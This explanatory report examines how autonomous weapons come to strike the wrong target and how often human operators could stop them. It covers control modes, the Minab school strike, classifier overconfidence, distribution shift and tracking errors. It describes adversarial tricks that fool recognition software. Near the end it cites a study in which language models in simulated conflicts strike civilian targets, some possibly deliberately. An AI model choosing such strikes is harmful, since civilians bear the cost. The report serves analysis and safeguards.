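# Wrong-target strikes by autonomous weapons and the chance of stopping them

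## How an autonomous weapon attacks, and what it means to stop it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, has had this ability since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and some classifications include even landmines. Governments today mostly debate a newer concern, which Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, trace to machine learning that could let a weapon operate in open, changing surroundings and target individual people. A radar transmitter can be identified by its signal, but no feature that simple distinguishes an army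 truck from the other trucks on a village road.

A wrong-target strike is an attack on an object or person that the weapon's software or its operator has mistaken for something else. The likelihood of such a strike, and whether anyone could prevent it, depend on how the attack unfolds and which parts of it people control.

### The steps of an attack

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, then dives into it. In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a crew launches one to search a five-by-five-kilometre area for military vehicles for up to forty minutes. It flies at 30 metres a second. An operator several kilometres away watches its video and holds an abort control, a button that cancels an attack after it has begun and before the warhead goes off. The munition does not need the operator's approval to attack,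 and it will do so unless someone presses the button.

The first step is activation. The crew enters the search box, the time limit and the target profile, then launches the munition. The target profile describes a kind of object in terms a sensor can measure, and the software compares that description with whatever the camera picks up. At launch, nobody knows which vehicle the munition will hit, or whether it will hit one at all, because the crew has chosen only a kind of object. Blanchard and Bruun see this as the general pattern of autonomous weapons, in which people decide in advance and in general terms, and the weapon selects the particular target during the attack.

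Next comes the search, in which the munition flies a pattern over the box while its camera scans the ground. Detection happens when the software marks a patch of the image as an object, perhaps because it is warm and about the size of a vehicle. In classification, the software compares that patch with the target profile and produces a score, say 0.91 for "rocket launcher". In selection, it applies a rule to decide whether the object is a target. The rule might accept anything that scores above 0.85 and is inside the box. The munition then turns towards the object from 900 metres away, and the approach lasts thirty seconds. The fuze fires at impact.

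Now suppose the object is a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The software misclassifies it, and after that only the operator can catch the mistake, because no later step in the software rechecks the classification. Selection checks the score and the position, which are both in order, and guidance keeps the lorry in the centre of the picture during the approach.

Real systems do not always separate these steps, and writers divide them differently. *Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, divides the operation of Israel's Iron Dome air defence system into two steps. The first, selection, is the radar finding and identifying an object. The second, engagement, includes judging from the object's direction and speed whether it is a viable target. The finer division is more useful for tracing an error, because a weapon can detect an object perfectly but classify it badly.

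### Who makes each choice

People can hand over few or many of these steps. Five arrangements cover most of the weapons in use.

| Step | Remote control | Last-mile autonomy | Approval mode | Veto mode | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Search | Person | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Detection | Person | Person | Software | Software | Software |
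| Classification | Person | Person | Software; a person checks | Software; a person may watch | Software |
| Selection | Person | Person | Person, from what the software proposes | Software, unless a person objects | Software |
| Approach | Person | Software | Software | Software, unless a person aborts | Software |
| Impact | Fuze | Fuze | Fuze | Fuze | Fuze |
| Real system | MQ-9 Reaper | Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Altius, as reportedly used | Phalanx | Harpy |

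With a remotely controlled weapon, the crew does nearly everything. The people flying an MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, work from a ground station, where they point its camera, recognise the target and release the weapon.

Last-mile autonomy is software that steers a drone through its final approach to a target a person has already chosen. Operators largely piloted the earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. The guidance system could then pursue the chosen target even if the radio link failed. The drones used in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, fit this definition less well. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the onboard software could also identify and prioritise targets.

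In approval mode, often called human in the loop, a person must approve each strike before it happens. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning in a supervising role. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on every target. Both descriptions come from the manufacturer, so they do not establish how every unit uses the drones.

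Veto mode, or human on the loop, reverses the default, so the strike happens unless a person stops it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles, can work this way. Its classification is contested. *Warfare* (2026) classes Phalanx, Iron Dome and automatic sentry guns as "out of the loop", although each may allow human control, on the grounds that no person can monitor and react at anything close to the machine's speed. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls weapons that operators can override "operator-supervised" but still counts them as autonomous weapons. The two schemes differ on whether a stop button matters if nobody could press it in time. Whether an operator could stop a particular weapon in time has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the weapon's label.

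Nobody can intervene after a fully autonomous weapon is launched. Harpy is the best-supported example. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets with no operator and no radio contact, but this is one side's account of its enemy's weapon. The evidence for the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is weaker still. A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya led some analysts to conclude that the drone had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

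The same weapon can belong in different columns of the table, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements determine what a system is as much as its hardware does. The most important fact for a reviewer is which mode the unit will use on the day, and a specification sheet does not show that.

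The boundary of selection is also less sharp than the table suggests. The Department of Defense calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" only if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator's choice of target then depends on an expectation about what will be in front of the missile.

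Such expectations go stale. Just Security gives the case of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones now search for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking what the commander selected, and the directive does not resolve the point. (A White House memorandum of 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update it.)

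The invented munition is clearly an autonomous weapon under the American definition, with an operator who can veto, because "military vehicles in this box" is a class of objects. A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons came to much the same view. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even where a person has set the target's parameters. In the final negotiations, the chair explained that this description still covers a system that itself determines which objects to attack within a given class. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

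### What counts as a wrong-target strike

People use "wrong strike" for different kinds of events. In a misidentification, the munition hits the object it selected, but that object is a farm lorry. In a miss, the software correctly selects a rocket launcher, but a gust or a guidance fault sends the warhead into the house next door. In a deliberate attack on a protected target, someone chooses to hit a hospital or an ambulance, and the weapon works as intended. This report counts only misidentifications as wrong-target strikes.

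The difference matters because the remedies differ. An operator watching the video may notice that the supposed launcher is a lorry. Before a miss, the video shows a legitimate target in the middle of the screen, so the operator has no reason to abort until perhaps the last instant. Better guidance would reduce misses but make a misidentification more likely to kill. An abort button offers no protection against a deliberate attack if the person who ordered the attack controls the button.

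Official categories do not clearly separate these cases. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. The term covers both misidentifications and misses, so a count of unintended engagements would not show how often a weapon's software mistakes one thing for another. On a plain reading, it does not cover a deliberate attack on a hospital. Real events can also be hard to classify. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 struck a wall beside the petrol station to which its operators had sent it. That looks more like a miss than a misidentification.

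### Weapons that strike and software that advises

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. Israel's "Where's Daddy?", a reported example, uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given place. Military planners can use decision support at many stages, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage after an attack, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only during a mission.

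An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will use force unless something prevents it, whereas, Blanchard and Bruun observe, the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Preventing harm from decision-support errors therefore depends almost entirely on whether users can and do challenge false outputs. The main threat to that is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are limits set before the attack, such as the munition's search box, time limit and target profile, and ways to intervene during it, such as the munition's abort button.

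A weapon in approval mode falls on the decision-support side of this contrast, even if it carries a warhead. Even if its software is badly wrong about the lorry, the lorry will survive as long as the operator looks and refuses. If a commander switches the same weapon to veto mode, its software and error rate stay the same, but every misidentification becomes an attack that somebody must stop.

### The four conditions for a stop

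In veto mode a wrong strike ends harmlessly through human action only if four things all happen. A person sees the error and objects. The person does so in time. The stop command reaches the weapon. The weapon obeys it. With O for the objection, T for in time, C for the command's arrival and W for the weapon's obedience, and taking as given that a wrong strike has begun, the chance of stopping it is

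P(stopped) = P(O) × P(T | O) × P(C | O, T) × P(W | O, T, C)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula starts with the share of wrong attacks to which the operator objects, then takes the share of those in which the objection comes early enough, the share of those in which the command gets through, and the share of those in which the munition breaks off. "Early enough" means within the stopping window, the time between when a person could first see the error and the last moment at which a stop command would work.

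In an illustrative case, operators of the invented munition object to 60 per cent of wrong attacks, half of those objections come in time, 90 per cent of the timely commands arrive, and the munition obeys 95 per cent of the commands it receives. The share of wrong attacks stopped is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 26 per cent. Roughly three in four still reach their target, although none of the four rates looks disastrous. The share stopped can never exceed the lowest rate, which here is the 50 per cent for timing. A flawless radio link would raise the share stopped only to about 29 per cent.

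The probabilities in the formula must stay conditional, because the factors influence one another. Suppose that testers measure timing separately, by sending stop commands at random moments during the approach, and find that 80 per cent come early enough. Multiplying that in would give a 41 per cent chance of a stop. But operators tend to recognise the lorry when it is large in the picture, and by then the munition is close. The formula should therefore use the share of operators' actual objections that come early enough, which may be much lower. Dependence can also raise the chance of a stop. An operator with a picture clear enough to spot the mistake probably has a working radio link, so commands that follow an objection may get through more often than commands in general.

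American policy addresses all four conditions, though unevenly. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that gives operators the ability to terminate an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. This covers timing, communication and obedience. To help operators notice errors, the department requires a readily understandable display, transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions off. These are sensible aids, but a display can accurately relay the weapon's identification of a rocket launcher when no rocket launcher is there. The law of war obliges attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which presupposes that someone is able to notice the mistake.

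In approval mode, stopping a wrong strike requires only the first of the four conditions. If the operator recognises the lorry and withholds consent, there is no deadline to meet, and the munition keeps circling if the radio link breaks. With the same 60 per cent rate of recognition, approval mode would prevent 60 per cent of wrong strikes, compared with 26 per cent in veto mode. The rate might not stay the same, since a person who approves targets all day may look at each one less carefully, or more carefully, than a person who watches for something to stop. Under full autonomy, the chance that an operator recognises the error is zero, so the chance of stopping the strike is also zero.

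The formula leaves out stops that no person makes. A munition's lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact with the operator, might be to break off and climb away. This would stop some wrong strikes, and some correct ones, without anyone objecting. The formula also does not account for correct strikes lost to caution. An operator who aborts every attack satisfies the first condition perfectly but makes the munition useless.

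## How the weapon comes to choose the wrong object

In the invented example, the munition's software gave a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes a score of 0.91 as a rocket launcher, and the munition attacked it. Several different faults could have caused that attack. The crew may have used old intelligence about the area. The target profile may fit pipe lorries as well as launchers. The classifier may have been working in conditions unlike those in its training images, or the guidance may have been tracking a real launcher and then switched to the lorry beside it. A reviewer who can tell these faults apart can look for most of them before launch.

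### Outdated or mislabelled target data

A planned attack on a fixed place starts from a database record that holds the place's coordinates, a label such as "naval headquarters", and the evidence for the label. An analyst can choose the wrong label, or the place can change without anyone updating the record. Either way, even if the planner copies the coordinates correctly and the weapon flies exactly to them, the warhead kills whoever is there now.

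Autonomous weapons have this problem too, because people still choose where the weapons search. Suppose a crew draws a munition's search box around a vehicle park that the army left last spring and a farmers' cooperative now uses. The box no longer contains a launcher, so anything the munition attacks there will be the wrong object. Even a very accurate classifier will sometimes mistake something else for a launcher.

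A target label's reliability depends partly on when a person last compared it with fresh evidence. The date of the file's last edit may be much more recent and means little. It also matters where analysts write down their doubts and whether those notes reach the database that planners use. By most accounts, American planners failed on both points before the strike on a school in Minab.

### The Minab school strike

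On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead range from 156, in Drop Site News reporting covered in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), to 168, in Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026). In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist objected that only sources tied to the Iranian government had supplied the figures. That objection has weakened since March, because Airwars has used dozens of sources to identify the dead by name.

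The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show new walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, completed by 2017 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Another, from 1 December 2025, shows people in front of the building, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A Reuters investigation found that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

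Amnesty International's evidence indicates that guided weapons struck the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the compound next door, rather than going astray. The weapon was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile, which flew to coordinates that people had chosen. It did not search an area for a kind of object or pick the school out from other buildings, so the Minab strike was a case of bad data, not autonomous selection. If the reported findings are right, it was still a wrong-target strike, because its planners mistook a school for a military building.

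Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times, on condition of anonymity, that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. According to CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, US Central Command, which conducted the attack, then based its coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a later CNN story that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If that is true, the attack went ahead even though some people knew the data might be out of date.

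The site should have gone through several checks. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on interviews with former military officials, explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate target". Analysts select such targets in advance, often years before a war, and military lawyers can scrutinise the target list. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But a reviewer with an outdated file labelled "naval base" has little reason to doubt it unless somebody compares an old satellite image with a new one. Software can make that comparison pixel by pixel, but a human reviewer commonly has to notice an anomaly and ask for it first. It is unclear whether anyone did.

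Haste and staff cuts made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large opening attack left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

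Most of the public argument has been about software. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges more than 150 kinds of data and helps planners list and rank targets. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Some staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

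Albergotti's sources blame the people who built and maintained the target list. He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but he cites no test of it, and a system that draws on the same database could repeat the old label.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because speed and misplaced trust can make a data error harder to catch without causing it. In neither account does software misidentify the school as a naval building. People applied that label years earlier and left it in place, which is why the reported findings point to outdated, human-curated data. On the Los Angeles Times' account, the software then carried the false label through planning at great speed, and staff trusted it to make a check that it did not make.

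On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its findings fit the account above less neatly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, since planners might have expected a commander at a place they already took for a base. But if the report of a commander prompted the attack, a more current site label might not have prevented it.

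The US government has never published an explanation. It first denied striking the area, and President Trump, without evidence, blamed Iran. On 11 March the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible, which Human Rights Watch (2026) called incompatible with "a blameless mistake". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. By June, according to Airwars, the government had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the investigators' report has been nearly complete for months, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The detailed account of the causes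 therefore still relies on unnamed officials.

### A target profile that civilian objects also fit

A camera can register a vehicle's warmth, length, shape and movement, but not whether it is military. If the munition's profile describes a warm vehicle, eight to twelve metres long, with a row of parallel tubes on its back, the pipe lorry matches it. The software has measured the lorry correctly, but the description is too broad. More training images will not help unless the software can learn from them a feature that distinguishes the lorry from the intended target, and the camera may not be able to see such a feature from 900 metres.

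This fault is older than machine learning. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet that matched the system's criteria for an anti-radar missile.

A sales video from October 2020 showed something similar in newer software. In it, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, the software also marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. An outsider cannot tell whether the target description was too loose or the classifier misidentified the objects. The company was advertising only the vehicle comparison, and buyers should expect errors like this one in comparisons it does not advertise.

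The practical test of a target profile is to write it out as a checklist, take it to the region where the unit will use the weapon, and count the civilian objects that match it. The count depends on the season and the hour. A profile that fits only launchers in January may also fit forty lorries carrying long loads in the irrigation season. If the developer's test images include launchers, tanks and empty fields but no such lorries, the results don't show how the weapon will respond to the objects it is most likely to strike by mistake.

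### How a classifier can be confident and wrong

The lorry's score of 0.91 looks like a probability, and an operator will probably read it as one. Many classifiers produce such scores with a formula called softmax. For each class k that the network knows, it computes a raw score z, and then turns the raw scores into shares of a whole:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Suppose the munition's classifier has three classes, and the picture of the lorry gets raw scores of 4.0 for "rocket launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0 for "tank". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.0, which add up to 60.1. The launcher's share is 54.6 divided by 60.1, or 0.91.

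The shares always add up to one, so this classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its designers give it that option. It must classify a combine harvester, which was not in its training data, as some mixture of launcher, lorry and tank. The shares also depend only on the gaps between the raw scores. If all three scores fall by 3, to 1.0, −1.5 and −3.0, the picture matches every class less strongly, but the launcher's share is still 0.91 and the operator sees the same number.

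A score of 0.91 is a true probability only if about 91 per cent of the objects that receive it are launchers. Testers can check this against images whose contents they know, and engineers can adjust the scores to match the results. But the adjusted scores are reliable only for images like those used in the check. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about a quarter of the time while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. Military Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying "It was confidently wrong" and reports that he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

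A network learns to use whatever separates the classes in its training images, which may not be what a person would use. If the launchers in those images mostly stand on bare earth and the lorries mostly stand on tarmac, the network learns to treat bare earth as evidence of a launcher. This shortcut works in every test that draws on the same images, but it leads the network to mistake a lorry in a ploughed field for a launcher. The confidence score doesn't reveal the error, because the image contains the pattern the network learned to associate with launchers.

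Failures in older systems are easier to trace. Engineers wrote the targeting logic of the Patriot and of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, as explicit if-then rules. According to a 2026 paper by ARI, an American AI policy group, such rules have also produced tragic accidents, but investigators could afterwards trace the logic from input to output. They could find the rule responsible, see why it applied, and change it. A trained network instead contains millions of numerical weights, none of which means "launcher". Retraining it may fix one error and introduce another.

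ARI also contrasts the two kinds of software by calling the older one deterministic, which is a little misleading, because a trained network with fixed weights will also normally give the same answer to the same image every time. The difference is that nobody wrote down the trained network's rule, so nobody can read it and predict which new images the network will get wrong. A reviewer can learn a great deal about a rule-based system by reading its specification, but has to test a trained one on the kinds of objects and scenes it will meet.

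### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which a unit uses it. It is the main reason a trained classifier's performance in the field differs from its test results. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how such data problems arise in military systems. Developers train and verify a system on a limited sample of data, but battlefields are harsh, changeable and full of people trying to mislead it. Some failures are therefore certain, though nobody can predict what they will be.

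In one example from Popular Science's account of the report, tests show that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, so soldiers can watch for that error. In another, an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people. No test included radiators, so the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. In a statement for UNIDIR, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That description fits the radiator example but is too pessimistic in general, because certain kinds of change predictably cause errors even when nobody can predict the specific error.

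A model can misidentify objects when the terrain differs from what it saw in training. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well over Russia or Germany. More varied training images only partly solve this. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on many landscapes but tested during development only in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust it, they keep the changes that improve the European results. After enough rounds, the model fits Europe too closely and does worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images. The paper presents this example, and another of a forest-trained model that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, as hazards rather than recorded incidents.

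Weather and light change what a camera records even when the place stays the same. A camera trained in desert glare might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. Maven's rate of correct identification fell by more than half in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

Differences in viewing angle can also cause errors, and loitering munitions are especially prone to them. Suppose the developer of the invented munition trained its classifier on pictures from surveillance drones, which look almost straight down. From above, a load of pipes and a set of launch tubes have different outlines. But the munition's camera views the lorry from low down and at a slant, so the pipes are foreshortened into a dark block behind the cab. The training images may show ten thousand lorries without including any from this angle.

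A weapon limited to certain kinds of target can still attack the wrong one. One proposal would let fully autonomous weapons attack only other machines, such as uncrewed drones. But Holland Michel told Popular Science that if such a weapon collects incomplete data about a building and ends up attacking the people inside, "you're back to square one".

A reviewer can identify much of the risk from the developer's records by checking where, in which months, from what height and with which sensor the training and test images were collected. These conditions should match the planned operation. An overall accuracy figure hides failures in particular conditions, so the results need to be broken down by terrain, weather and angle. The most informative test uses images from a region the developers never looked at while adjusting the model. In the field, an implausible count is a warning. If analysts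 expect two launchers in a farming district and the munitions report thirty, the classifier has probably detected objects of a kind that wasn't in its training data.

### Camouflage and deception

Camouflage mostly makes a weapon overlook real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Overlooking a target is not itself a wrong-target strike, but people's attempts to fix the problem can lead to one.

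A commander whose munitions keep returning without attacking may ask for a lower threshold. If the crew lowers it from 0.85 to 0.60, the munition will attack some launchers under nets that it used to pass over, but also every lorry that scores between 0.60 and 0.85. The better an army hides its vehicles, the larger the civilian share of what the camera sees clearly, because farmers don't hide theirs. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged, and his company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

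Deception makes an object register as something it is not. Civilian researchers have shown that small changes can be enough. One team put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85. Another stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified it as an iPod. Few people would have mistaken the apple for an iPod, so a human check may catch such deceptions if someone has time to look.

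False data can also mislead a weapon about what surrounds its target. Holland Michel describes a reconnaissance drone that, because of deception or bad data, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on the rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving fight they might have no time to check. If the crew of an autonomous weapon relied on the same rating, the weapon would start its search from a false assumption about civilians in the area.

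Disagreement between independent sensors is the best warning of deception, because a trick that fools a camera often fails against radar. A weapon with only one sensor lacks this check, so reviewers should ask whether anyone outside the development team has tried to fool it, and whether a unit can lower the threshold without a new review.

### Tracking that jumps to another object

The munition can select a real launcher and still hit a lorry. After selection, a separate part of the software, the tracker, has to find the same object again in each video frame. It predicts where the object should be, searches around that point, and takes whatever matches best. This usually works well because little changes between frames.

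The tracker can switch to the wrong object when its view is interrupted. If a launcher drives behind a barn at 10 metres a second and stays out of sight for three seconds, it could be anywhere within about 30 metres of where it disappeared. If a lorry then pulls out on the far side, at roughly the right spot and heading in the right direction, the tracker treats it as the launcher and keeps it in the centre of the picture. By then the munition has flown 90 metres closer, and its software does not recheck the classification. Smoke, dust, a sharp turn by the munition or two vehicles passing close together can have the same effect.

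Missiles could already switch from one target to another in the 1980s. In 1982, Britain lost the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship it had requisitioned for the Falklands War. According to the usual account, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships, and a warship released clouds of metal strips to draw the missiles away. The missiles flew toward these decoys, continued past them, and then locked on to the container ship.

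Tracking errors matter even for weapons that leave the choice of target to a person. In approval mode, the operator may have studied the launcher carefully and been right to approve the attack. With last-mile autonomy, the operator picked the launcher by hand. In either case, if the track jumps to another object during the approach, the weapon heads for that object instead, and the software's record may still show an approved target under the same track number.

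Flight logs can reveal the fault. The box that the tracker draws around its target should move smoothly and keep roughly the same shape, so a sudden leap or change of size is a reason to check the video. Tests with a single vehicle on an open range will never produce a jump, so the test needs similar vehicles that cross paths and pass behind buildings. The developer should also be able to say whether the software classifies the object again after losing sight of it.

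### Failed friend-or-foe identification

Military aircraft and ships often identify each other by radio. One sends a coded question, and a transponder on the other returns a coded answer. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, switched off, jammed or set to yesterday's code.

If a defence system treats any aircraft that doesn't reply to a transponder query as hostile, it can mark more friendly aircraft than enemy ones, even when most transponders work. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft and two hostile ones are in the air, and 5 per cent of the friendly transponders are not working. The system queries them all and gets no reply from ten friendly aircraft and the two hostile ones, so five out of six aircraft it marks as hostile are friendly.

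Air-defence units also share what they see over data links, which can introduce more errors. Two radars may report one aircraft at slightly different positions, so the network lists it twice, once as a friend and once as unknown. When two aircraft fly close together, the system may swap their labels. Each unit's equipment can pass its own tests even when the exchange of data between units fails. Friend-or-foe identification failed before the Patriot battery shot down the British jet in 2003, and again before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024, though other errors contributed to both losses.

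The developer has to decide what the software does when an object doesn't reply to a transponder query. It can treat the object as unknown and wait for other evidence, or it can count the lack of a reply as evidence for attacking. Testers should switch off some friendly transponders on purpose and test the weapon together with the other systems it will work beside. Transponder queries give civilians on the ground no protection, because a farm lorry carries no military transponder and so doesn't reply, just as an enemy launcher wouldn't.

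## Estimating how often it will be wrong, and comparing it with people

Even if the maker of the invented munition honestly measures its classifier and advertises it as 95 per cent accurate, more than half of the munition's attacks could hit the wrong thing, because that share also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. A buyer who saw the advertised figure might expect the share to be about one in twenty.

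### From accuracy to wrong attacks

Suppose the search box contains 200 vehicles, 10 military and 190 civilian. The classifier recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones as military. On average, it flags 9 military vehicles and 9.5 civilian ones, so 51 per cent of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy is still about 95 per cent, because it classifies 189.5 of the 200 vehicles correctly, but software that never flagged anything would also be 95 per cent accurate.

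With M military and C civilian vehicles, a recognition rate r and a false-flag rate f, the calculation is

share of flags that are wrong = (f × C) / (r × M + f × C)

| Military and civilian vehicles | Military recognised | Civilian wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 190 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 51% |
| 10 and 190 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 17% |
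| 10 and 190 | 60% | 5% | 6 | 9.5 | 61% |
| 10 and 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |

The software is identical in the first and last rows, but the share of wrong flags falls from 51 to 5 per cent because the traffic differs. People tend to ignore the base rate, which is the proportion of real targets among everything the software examines. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on finding damage in structures from images, compares the problem to medical screening. Even a very accurate test for a rare disease can produce mostly false alarms, because far more healthy people than sick people take it.

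American planners seem to reason similarly about war at sea. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses why commanders might accept a less reliable algorithm in the western Pacific than in a city. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the Pentagon's Maven programme, says people have argued to her that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so nearly everything left in it would be hostile. The arithmetic is sound if the ships have left. If a crew assumes they have but a fishing fleet is still there, the first row of the table applies.

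A reviewer can also start with an acceptable share of wrong flags and calculate the false-flag rate needed to achieve it. For only one in twenty flags to be wrong among the original 200 vehicles, the munition would need a false-flag rate of about 0.25 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 400. That is one-twentieth of the 5 per cent rate that gave an accuracy of 95 per cent.

The share of wrong flags equals the share of wrong attacks only if the munition attacks the first vehicle it flags and is equally likely to meet any of the flagged vehicles first. If the lorries use open roads and the launchers hide under trees, the munition will probably meet a lorry first. It may also pass the same lorry several times in forty minutes. If its errors on each pass were independent, a 5 per cent chance of a false flag would grow to 14 per cent over three passes. But a lorry that looks harmless on the first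 pass will probably look harmless on the next, so the increase should be smaller. The reviewer still needs to know whether the maker's error rate is per video frame, per pass or per vehicle.

A commander may find a count per mission more useful than any of these percentages. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts and uses a "civilian target rate", the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation. Those strikes can be deliberate, so the rate doesn't measure misidentification, but a similar average would work for the munition. In the first row's conditions, twenty launches that each ended in an attack would produce about ten wrong-target strikes.

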